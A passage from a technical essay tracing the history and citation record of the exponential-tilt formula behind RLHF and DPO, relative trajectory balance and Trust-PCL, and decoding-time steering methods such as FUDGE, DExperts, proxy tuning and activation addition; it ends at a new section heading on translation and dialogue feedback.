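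In 2006 Emanuel Todorov studied a controller that directly sets the probability of each next state of a system and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the way the system would move on its own. The best controller multiplies each natural transition probability by $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the lowest cost still to come from the next state, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This applies the tilt one step at a time. Todorov valued this formulation because it turns a hard nonlinear control problem into a linear one.

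Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün reached a similar formula in 2010 for robot learning. They limited the divergence between new and old behaviour, whereas RLHF penalizes it. Their solution also multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential, and the quantity corresponding to $\beta$ is calculated along with it.

By 2018 the idea was established enough for a tutorial. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) gives each step of a task a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of a yes to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the step's reward. Rewards must then be zero or negative, which subtracting a constant can ensure. Given a yes at every step, the probability of a whole sequence of steps is proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward.

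Levine assumes for simplicity that all actions are equally likely beforehand, and notes that any other starting distribution can be included in the reward. Adding $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward makes the reference model the starting distribution and produces the tilt with $\beta=1$. Levine also warns that when an action has random consequences, this kind of inference yields a policy that takes large risks for a small chance of a high reward. The problem doesn't arise for language models, because choosing a token always just appends it to the text.

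Levine writes in the tutorial that the link between control and inference "is not a new one", and names work by Todorov, Brian Ziebart, Bert Kappen and Marc Toussaint. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) likewise treats the tutorial as a key reference that continues earlier work by Todorov.

Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman brought the formula to text generation in 2021. They specified properties that a model's output should have on average, for example that half of its biographies should be about women, and looked for the distribution with those properties that is closest to the original model. This distribution is the original model multiplied by an exponential of the weighted properties.

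### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply this way of thinking to RLHF. They treat the reference model as a prior, a distribution held before seeing any evidence, and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The tilt is then the posterior, the prior updated on the evidence. Since $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, maximizing it means finding the trainable policy closest to that posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues describe the perspective as "underappreciated", which doesn't claim that it is new, and they credit Levine and Khalifa's group for related accounts.

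Their first argument for it is that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Better training cannot prevent this, and even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have the same effect. They argue that maximizing reward without a penalty makes language models repetitive and less fluent. They add that Khalifa's method, which minimizes a divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with a penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes the divergence, not because it maximizes the reward.

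The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. For the penalized objective, the two descriptions are algebraically the same, so no experiment on that objective can distinguish between them. Korbak and colleagues do, however, clearly separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A system may fail because the target is wrong or because training never gets near it, and these two failures need different remedies.

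The separation also exposes a choice that the reward-maximizing description hides, namely which responses to average the divergence over. RLHF uses the policy's own responses, while Khalifa's method uses the target's. RLHF therefore penalizes a policy heavily for responses that are unlikely under the target, but only lightly for ignoring some of the good ones. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), on faster training for language models, lists this tendency to lose variety as a drawback of the usual objective, along with its need for fresh samples from the current policy.

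Korbak and colleagues admit that their account is incomplete. It does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. It also offers little help in choosing practical settings.

### Solving for the reward

All of this work starts with a reward and looks for a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, went the other way and asked which reward a given policy would be best for. The answer is the identity from above, solved for $r$:

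$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The unmanageable sum $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model of human choices uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

$$P(y_+\succ y_-\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

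Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fitting it to recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the collected pairs. A language model can compute every probability in it directly. Training needs stored comparisons, the policy and a frozen reference model, and generates no new text.

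The two-response example shows the cancellation. The tilt gave probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 against reference probabilities of 0.5, so the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, just as the original rewards do, though neither equals its response's reward. Adding $\log Z\approx0.62$ to both recovers the rewards, 1 and 0.

Discarding $Z(x)$ is harmless because shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be shifted in this way to take the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

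The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_+)\big),\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the sigmoid gives a weight of 0.5. The weight grows for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly and shrinks for pairs it ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model degenerated.

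The weight never quite reaches zero, though. If every annotator prefers the same response of a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, for any value of $\beta$. The same happens when a reward model is fitted to such a pair, but a KL penalty still applies when the policy is then trained.

The experiments used DPO to train models of up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment and the true reward was available, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at a given KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Ahmadian and colleagues later found that RLOO outperformed DPO, so the argument for using DPO has been more about its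 simplicity than the quality of its results.

### Who gets the credit

Rafailov and colleagues credit the tilt to earlier work. They introduce it with the words "following prior work" and cite Peters and Stefan Schaal (2007) on robot control, Xue Bin Peng and others (2019) on a related regression method, and two papers on language models, by Tomasz Korbak, Hady Elsahar and others (2022) and by Dongyoung Go and others (2023). Their reference list omits Korbak's other paper, on Bayesian inference, as well as Todorov, Khalifa, and the 2010 paper by Peters and others. They use Levine's tutorial later to discuss why PPO is unstable.

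DPO therefore revives the tilt, with credit to earlier work, and adds a real extension. The paper's citations for the tilt go back to 2007 and could have gone back to 2006, but a paper need not cite every earlier appearance of a result it attributes to others. Rafailov and colleagues describe their key insight as the mapping between rewards and policies, which lets them turn a loss on rewards into a loss on policies.

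The conference and preprint versions of the paper differ in how they credit the penalized objective. Rafailov and colleagues state it without a citation in the NeurIPS version. The preprint attributes it to "prior works" and cites two papers by Natasha Jaques and others, who had used KL control to train sequence models, including dialogue systems. The missing citation is therefore an omission only in the conference version.

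Later papers have been less careful than the DPO paper about crediting the tilt. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), which presents a method for adapting a language model's answers to individual users, states the tilt as a proposition in its appendix, credits it in the heading to Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper, and proves it again. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, call it the "standard closed-form solution" and cite Levine. They use it to show that if the reward is the log-probability the reference model gives a response, the tilt raises each reference probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta=1$, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06.

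| Work | Earlier work it names | What the citation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | Todorov (2008), Toussaint (2009), Ziebart (2010), Kappen (2011, 2012) | The link between control and inference |
| Korbak and colleagues | Levine (2018), Khalifa (2021) | Related accounts based on divergence |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Peters and Schaal (2007), Peng (2019), Korbak and Elsahar (2022), Go (2023) | The tilt |
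| Yu and colleagues | Rafailov (2023) | The tilt |
| Tomihari and Sato | Levine (2018) | The tilt |

Both 2026 citations misplace credit, but neither error is serious. Calling the formula "standard" implies that it is not recent, and people often cite a tutorial as they would a textbook. Yu and colleagues may have meant only that they took the statement from the DPO paper. Anyone who follows either citation will find older work cited there. But readers who don't follow the citations may be misled, and someone who read only *EXACT* would date the formula to 2023.

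A summary can lead readers to the same mistake without containing a wrong citation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the closed-form solution as "the key idea of DPO". The solution is central to DPO, but a newcomer could easily take the phrase to mean that DPO introduced it.

Two papers are examples of misplaced credit, but they are too few to establish how common it is. Measuring that would require sampling papers that state the tilt and recording whom each one cites for it, and whether the citation is for the formula itself or only for the paper's wording of it.

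### Relative trajectory balance and Trust-PCL

The identity behind DPO also underlies a clearer case of uncited reuse, involving generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and others introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a given positive score, instead of finding only the highest-scoring object.

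Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, used this approach to fine-tune generative models. They worked mainly with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Let $\tau$ be the full sequence of steps that ends in object $y$, and $R(y)$ the positive score. They require, for every $\tau$,

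$$Z\,\pi_\theta(\tau)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,R(y)$$

If this holds, the trained model samples from the reference model reweighted by $R$. Their loss, relative trajectory balance, is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. With $R=e^{r/\beta}$ it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTB}}=\left(\log Z+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $Z$ is a number that the program learns along with the policy. A text has only one possible sequence of steps, so for an ordinary language model $\tau$ and $y$ are the same thing.

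Ofir Nachum and others had published *Trust-PCL* (2017) seven years earlier, and presented it at a conference in 2018. They wanted a method for continuous control, such as moving simulated robots, that could learn from old data as well as from fresh trials. It is a trust-region method, which means that it limits how far the policy moves from an anchor policy. In their tests it reached higher rewards than TRPO, the standard trust-region method of the time, and needed fewer trials. When training uses complete sequences and the rewards along each sequence add up to $r(y)$, its loss is

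$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Trust-PCL}}=\left(-V+r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right)^2$$

Here $V$ is a learned estimate of the best penalized reward obtainable from the starting point. By the earlier calculation, that best value is $\beta\log Z$. Setting $V=\beta\log Z$ and multiplying the bracket in the relative trajectory balance loss by $-\beta$ gives the bracket in the Trust-PCL loss, so

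$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Trust-PCL}}=\beta^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTB}}$$

Deleu, Nouri and colleagues published this proof in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025). For a fixed $\beta$, the extra factor only rescales the loss, so the same policy minimizes both losses. Researchers had already found reinforcement learning counterparts for other GFlowNet losses, but those matches required a correction to the reward, and this one does not. The proof covers the loss function and does not make the two papers' experiments or applications the same.

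A zero loss in either method means that the penalized reward is the same for every response. Rafailov and colleagues solved this identity for the reward. That rearrangement was thus implicit in the reinforcement learning literature by 2017, but DPO's reference list does not include Trust-PCL. This matters little, because the rearrangement takes only one logarithm. Trust-PCL also needs to know the rewards, whereas DPO does not, because it inserts the expression for the reward into a model of human choices, where the constant cancels.

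Deleu and colleagues also show that when the samples come from the current policy, the gradient of relative trajectory balance equals the gradient of REINFORCE with a KL penalty, divided by $\beta$. The learned constant $\beta\log Z$ acts as the baseline. Some versions replace this constant with a batch average, as *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* does for language models. If the batch consists of several fresh responses to one prompt, the average is the group-mean baseline of the previous section, and the update equals RLOO's up to a constant factor. The method's advantage over RLOO must come from training on older samples, where RLOO's derivation no longer applies.

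The proof conflicts with a conclusion that Venkatraman and colleagues drew from an experiment. To motivate their method, relative trajectory balance, they trained a diffusion model on 25 clusters of points in a plane, then set as the target a distribution that keeps only nine of them. Their method came close to the target, but reinforcement learning with a tuned KL penalty did not, and they reported that such methods "yield inaccurate inference". That cannot be true of such methods in general if their own loss is a reinforcement learning loss with a KL penalty.

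Deleu and colleagues traced the problem to two meanings of the word "reward". In the GFlowNet literature, the reward is the positive score $R$, while in reinforcement learning it is the logarithm of that score, multiplied by $\beta$. Venkatraman and colleagues had given $R$ to the reinforcement learning method, which therefore aimed at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,R$. Suppose $\beta=1$, and a wanted cluster has a score of 1 while an unwanted one has a score near 0. The correct target gives the unwanted cluster almost no weight. The mistaken target gives it a weight of about $e^0=1$, compared with $e\approx2.7$ for the wanted cluster, so even a perfectly trained model would still produce samples from it.

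With the reward corrected, REINFORCE with a KL penalty recovered the target about as accurately as relative trajectory balance. In the same run, however, Deleu and colleagues also used the same exploratory samples as the competing method, reweighted them to correct for their origin, and moved the penalty into the reward so that the baseline covered it. The algebra proves that the original comparison had the wrong target, but the new run does not show how much each change contributed. The run also used a toy problem, and Deleu and colleagues expect relative trajectory balance, or Trust-PCL, to have clearer advantages on harder tasks.

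Relative trajectory balance is uncited reuse by the definitions used here, because Venkatraman and colleagues do not cite Trust-PCL. They did credit related work in their own field, describing the method in another 2024 GFlowNet paper, on molecular simulation, as "effectively equivalent" to theirs. They also extended the earlier result by proving it for diffusion models and applying it to image generation, robot control and filling in missing sentences in short stories. On the story task, their method beat the best of the ordinary left-to-right language models they compared.

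They do not appear to have published a reply to the proof. A revised version of their preprint, which cites work from 2025, keeps the sentence about inaccurate inference and still does not mention Trust-PCL, though it may predate the proof. This was hardly a dispute between rival groups, since most of each paper's authors work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both.

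## Controllable text generation and its return as decoding-time alignment

RLHF and DPO move a language model towards the exponential tilt by changing its weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene during decoding, the step in which a program turns the model's probabilities into text. Researchers in controllable generation developed several such methods between about 2019 and 2022, mostly to control a text's topic, sentiment or toxicity. From 2023, alignment researchers pursued similar methods, often under the name "decoding-time alignment". They wanted to avoid the cost and instability of reinforcement learning, and to change the goal without retraining.

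The older methods reweight a large model's next-token probabilities with a classifier, shift its logits with two small models, or alter its internal activations. All three approaches have later counterparts in alignment research, and most of the later papers cite their predecessors.

### Reweighting tokens with a classifier

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, started from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has written the tokens $x_{<i}$ and the finished text should have some property $a$, such as formality. The probability of the next token, given that the text will turn out to be formal, is

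$$P(x_i\mid x_{<i},a)=\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,P(a\mid x_{<i},x_i)}{P(a\mid x_{<i})}$$

The language model supplies the first factor. A classifier supplies the second by estimating the probability that the finished text will have the property, given the text so far and the candidate token. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to multiply the two factors and rescale the results.

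If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier gives them scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.12 and 0.36. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.48, gives new probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the token that was less likely is now three times as likely as the other.

The classifier has to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property, so Yang and Klein trained it on the beginnings of texts, labelling each according to whether the whole text had the property. They regard this as the key difference from earlier "weighted decoding", which evaluated the text written so far. In one of their examples, the model had to complete a couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put "clear" on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth.

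For a fuller test they took the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. GPT-2 Medium managed this 44% of the time with FUDGE, compared with 21% after fine-tuning and never without help. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time, which reflects the narrowness of the check.)

GeDi, which Ben Krause and others introduced in 2020, builds its classifier from a language model that takes a label, such as toxic or non-toxic, as part of its input. It applies Bayes' rule to the probabilities under each label to classify every possible next token. FUDGE has to run its classifier on each candidate token, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable. They cite GeDi and describe it as strong but reliant on several heuristics.

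FUDGE has a closer connection to RLHF than its date and vocabulary suggest. Multiply its formula over all the tokens of a text $X$, and each denominator cancels the classifier's factor from the step before:

$$\prod_i P(x_i\mid x_{<i},a)=P(X)\,\frac{P(a\mid X)}{P(a)}$$

This is the exponential tilt with reward $r=\beta\log P(a\mid X)$. With a perfect classifier, FUDGE would therefore sample exactly from the distribution that RLHF tries to reach for that reward. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) makes the same connection starting from the reward. In the Bayesian view of the tilt, it takes the evidence $e^{r/\beta}$ to be proportional to the probability that a person prefers the response. Its method needs no classifier for unfinished text. It cuts a response at a random point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a probability that depends on the change in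 reward and length.

### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, put a value function where FUDGE has a classifier. The value $V$ of an unfinished response is the average reward it would earn if the reference model wrote the rest. For a candidate token $z$ after the partial response $y_{\le t}$, the new probability is

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;e^{\lambda V(x,\,y_{\le t},\,z)}$$

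where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the control. This is FUDGE's rule whenever $\lambda V$ equals the logarithm of the classifier's probability. Setting $\lambda V$ to $\log 0.2$ and $\log 0.9$ in the two-token example gives 0.25 and 0.75 again. Yang and Klein had also pointed out that one could adjust the strength of control by multiplying the classifier's output by a constant. They chose not to, because it departs from Bayes' rule.

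FUDGE's classifier estimates the average probability that the finished text will have the property, while Controlled Decoding averages the reward. In Mudgal's experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward was the logarithm of a probability. Suppose that after a certain token, half of the possible endings have a 0.9 probability of being acceptable and the other half have a 0.1 probability. FUDGE multiplies the token's probability by the average, 0.5. Controlled Decoding with $\lambda=1$ averages the logarithms, which gives a factor of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$. The two factors are equal only when all endings are equally good, and otherwise Controlled Decoding penalizes the token more.

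Mudgal and colleagues claim as new "an exact connection between controlled decoding and KL-regularized reinforcement learning". Their proof concerns an objective that balances reward against divergence one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind RLHF and DPO. For whole responses, the cancellation shown above requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which FUDGE's classifier estimates when the reward is $\beta\log P(a\mid X)$. In this respect, FUDGE's 2021 formula is closer to the RLHF objective than Mudgal and colleagues' 2023 formula.

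In Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues revive and extend FUDGE's approach and give it full credit. They call one of their two variants CD-FUDGE, state that Yang and Klein had already used this kind of token-by-token sampling, and prove that FUDGE's training method leads to the right value function under certain conditions. They also cite GeDi and a 2017 paper by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky that used a form of Q-learning, a standard way to learn values, to raise BLEU or ROUGE, which are automatic scores for translations and summaries.

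One extension, the other variant CD-Q, trains the score of an unfinished response to match the average score one token later, so it can learn from stored responses that the reference model did not write. Another extension samples several blocks of tokens, keeps the one with the best score and continues from there. When the goal was only to produce longer replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses.

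The older rule of reweighting individual tokens did less well on helpfulness and harmlessness, where it hardly improved on the other methods, whether the scores came from CD-FUDGE or CD-Q. Choosing among blocks improved the replies substantially, but not as much as choosing among complete responses. Part of the difficulty may be the scorers, which picked the preferred response in about 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

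### ARGS

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a weighted reward to the language model's output for each candidate token $v$:

$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x)+w\,r(x,v)$$

Here $x$ includes everything written so far. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, interprets the first term as the raw logit, the score that a model exponentiates and rescales to get a probability. On that reading, sampling from the new scores at the standard temperature of 1 gives each candidate a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)\,e^{w\,r(x,v)}$. This is the Controlled Decoding formula with $wr$ in place of $\lambda V$, and it is FUDGE's formula when $wr$ is the logarithm of the classifier's probability. ARGS scores only the most probable tokens this way, and its main version picks the one with the highest score instead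 of sampling.

A more important difference is what $r$ measures. Khanov and colleagues use an ordinary reward model, trained on pairs of complete responses, to score unfinished ones. ARGS therefore scores the text as it stands, a problem that Yang and Klein had set out to correct in weighted decoding. In the experiments, the average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward. A forward-looking score is meant to solve that problem, but they did not test one.

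Their section on related work cites PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. It states that earlier research on guiding individual tokens had not connected decoding directly to alignment, especially through a reward model. It also names a 2023 paper by Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel as concurrent work. Controlled Decoding, which was only a few months old, does not appear in that section. ARGS is thus a credited revival too. The distinction it draws is fair, since FUDGE and GeDi relied on classifiers for properties such as topic and toxicity, and not on a model of human preferences. But "novel framework", the phrase in the abstract, could easily lead a reader to think that the formula was new. (Khanov and colleagues also cite Rennie's captioning paper.)

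On a standard dialogue dataset, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated its answers at least as highly as those from greedy decoding in 64.33% of comparisons. The GPT-4 result is more informative, because the reward model that scored the text had also guided its generation. On another dataset, ARGS achieved a slightly higher reward than either PPO or DPO without training the policy. With ten candidates per token, generation took about 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

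Later papers differ in how far back they trace the idea. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites FUDGE and Controlled Decoding together. It also mistakenly lists FUDGE among methods that apply a reward model for complete responses to incomplete text, although Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier on incomplete text. In February 2026, Yu and colleagues credited decoding-time alignment to five papers from 2024 and 2025, including Controlled Decoding and ARGS. Their related work section does not mention FUDGE or GeDi. The five citations are appropriate for the newer term "decoding-time alignment", and Controlled Decoding and ARGS both cite FUDGE, but a reader who stops at the 2026 paper would date the start of this research about three years too late.

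### Adding the difference between two small models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a large model with two others. They fine-tune an "expert" on text with the wanted property and an "anti-expert" on text with the unwanted one. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the large model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new logits are

$$\tilde z=z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \tilde P\ \propto\ P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

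Suppose the large model again gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The expert gives them 0.5 each, and the anti-expert gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With $\alpha=1$ the products are $0.6\times0.5/0.8=0.375$ and $0.4\times0.5/0.2=1$, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. The expert's probabilities are equal, so the first token loses probability only because the anti-expert gives it a higher probability than the second.

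The ratio $P^+/P^-$ serves much the same purpose as FUDGE's classifier. If every text is of either the wanted or the unwanted kind, Bayes' rule makes the ratio proportional to the odds that a text continuing with this token is of the wanted kind. DExperts therefore multiplies by these odds, while FUDGE multiplies by the corresponding probability.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with GeDi and with PPLM, a 2019 method that changes the model's activations. GPT-2 Large generated 25 short continuations for each of a set of harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier checked the continuations for toxicity.

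| Method | What it changes | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | Nothing | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | Hidden activations | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | Token probabilities, through a classifier | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | Logits, through two other models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM was so slow that it was tested on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000. The experts in the table are as large as the model they steer, but much smaller ones did just as well (11.8%). The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose interface gave only the 100 most probable tokens, reducing the toxicity figure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

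Two years later, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrived at the formula from reinforcement learning. The five of them had also written the DPO paper, with one further co-author. They compute DPO's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, from a small model before and after fine-tuning, and use it to tilt a large model that nobody has fine-tuned. For each token this gives

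$$\tilde\pi\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{large}}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{small}}}$$

This is the DExperts formula with $\alpha=1$, where the tuned small model is the expert and the untuned one is the anti-expert. The October 2023 preprint introduces emulated fine-tuning as "a novel technique", but its reference list does not include DExperts, FUDGE, GeDi or PPLM. The preprint is therefore a case of uncited reuse. This label does not cover the version that Mitchell and colleagues published at ICLR in 2024.

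Despite the omission, Mitchell and colleagues do credit other earlier work. For the tilt, they cite the 2010 paper by Peters and others and Korbak's paper on Bayesian inference. They also explain how their method differs from contrastive decoding, a more recent technique that subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, and they describe Deng and Raffel's paper as concurrent. They cover reinforcement learning thoroughly but cite little work on controllable generation from before 2022, so they may have derived the formula independently.

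The main contribution of Mitchell and colleagues is using the formula to vary the size of the pretrained model and the size of the fine-tuned one separately, which ordinary training does not allow. Across three families of models, a larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly made the answers more helpful. A large pretrained model steered by small ones achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model would bring. Mitchell and colleagues also combined a reward for helpfulness with one for harmlessness and adjusted the balance while the model was writing. DExperts had already noted in a footnote that the formula could take several experts, but had not tried it.

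Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, published the same arrangement three months after the preprint. Three of them had worked on DExperts. They write that their equation comes from DExperts and note that Mitchell's "contemporary work" applies it too. They also credit Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, with briefly exploring the idea of combining logits from several models. To adapt a translation system to a new kind of text, Dou and colleagues used models for a related task to capture how the new text differed from the old, then applied that difference to the translation model.

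Proxy tuning thus adds no new formula, and "Tuning Language Models by Proxy" does not claim one. Its contribution is a broad set of tests. With Llama 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter pair steered an untuned 70-billion-parameter model and closed, on average, 88% of the gap to the version that Meta had tuned directly. Results varied widely by task. On open-ended questions that invite false answers, the steered model did better than the directly tuned one. On grade-school mathematics, steering raised the score from 9.6% to 32.0%, about half of the gap to the directly tuned model's 51.8%. In programming, the steered large models usually did no better than the small tuned model alone.

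The same team also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, because the interface showed only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partial answer. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Both small models were worse at the task than GPT-3.5, so the gain came from the difference between the two small models.

By 2026, mixing logits had become a familiar approach to personalization. Yu and colleagues describe it as a main alternative to writing user preferences into the prompt, citing two 2025 methods, PAD and Drift, as examples. Their earliest citation for adjusting token probabilities more broadly is from 2023, and they do not mention DExperts in their introduction or related work. Their objection is that each additional model adds to the cost of running the system.

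### Changing hidden activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. Successive layers transform this list and the last layer produces logits from it, so changing the activations changes what the model writes.

PPLM (plug-and-play language model) does this with gradients. Sumanth Dathathri and others, who introduced it in 2019, attached a small classifier to the model's top layer. Before producing each token, the program uses gradients to shift the model's activations so that the classifier assigns the wanted property a higher probability. Repeating these calculations makes PPLM slow. It also did badly in both of the comparisons above, with almost no effect on toxicity and no successful couplets. Researchers promoting competing methods ran those tests, but Yang and Klein offer a plausible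 reason for the failure on couplets. PPLM's predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because the top layer does not hold that information in an accessible form.

Nishant Subramani and others simplified the intervention in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They looked for a single list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes a frozen model produce a chosen sentence $x_1,\dots,x_T$:

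$$\hat v=\arg\max_{v}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,v)$$

The search again uses gradients, but they change only the vector, which the program can store. Subramani's team tried inserting the vector at different points, from the first layer to the last. A 2019 paper by Subramani and others, which Yang and Klein cite, had already shown that careful changes to a model's hidden state can make it produce arbitrary text.

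Activation addition drops the search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Alexander Turner and others run the model on two contrasting prompts, record the activations at layer $l$ for each, and take the difference. They then add a multiple of it while the model processes a new prompt:

$$h^{l}\ \leftarrow\ h^{l}+c\,\big(h^{l}_{+}-h^{l}_{-}\big)$$

Making the vector takes only two passes through the model, but the researchers still have to choose the layer $l$ and the strength $c$ by trial and error.

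Adding a vector to the activations resembles DExperts, since both methods add a scaled difference between something wanted and something unwanted. The two have the same form when the vector is added just before the output layer. That layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, and $W(h+v)=Wh+Wv$, so the vector adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. The DExperts adjustment changes with every new word, because its two experts take the text so far as input. A fixed vector can have a more varied effect when it is added at an earlier layer, since later layers combine it with the rest of the text. That may be part of why the middle layers work best.

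Turner and colleagues cite Subramani's 2022 paper for this finding about the middle layers, so activation addition is not uncited reuse. The equations also differ. Subramani's method searches for a vector that makes the model reproduce a particular sentence, while activation addition subtracts one recorded state from another. Turner and colleagues call their method "optimization-free", which accurately describes what it adds.

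Later work still cites both papers, though not equally. *SteerVLM* (2025), which applies activation steering to models that handle images as well as text, cites both. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites activation addition but not Subramani's paper, even though the latter had used the term "steering vector" in its title in 2022.

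## Learning from human feedback in translation and dialogue before RLHF

Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation and dialogue systems on real or simulated human feedback, such as readers' ratings of translations or chatbot users' replies, which show how a conversation is going. Histories of RLHF often start instead with a 2017 paper in which Paul Christiano and others trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of short video clips. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and others at OpenAI applied the same idea to a pretrained language model, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

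### Learning from one score per translation

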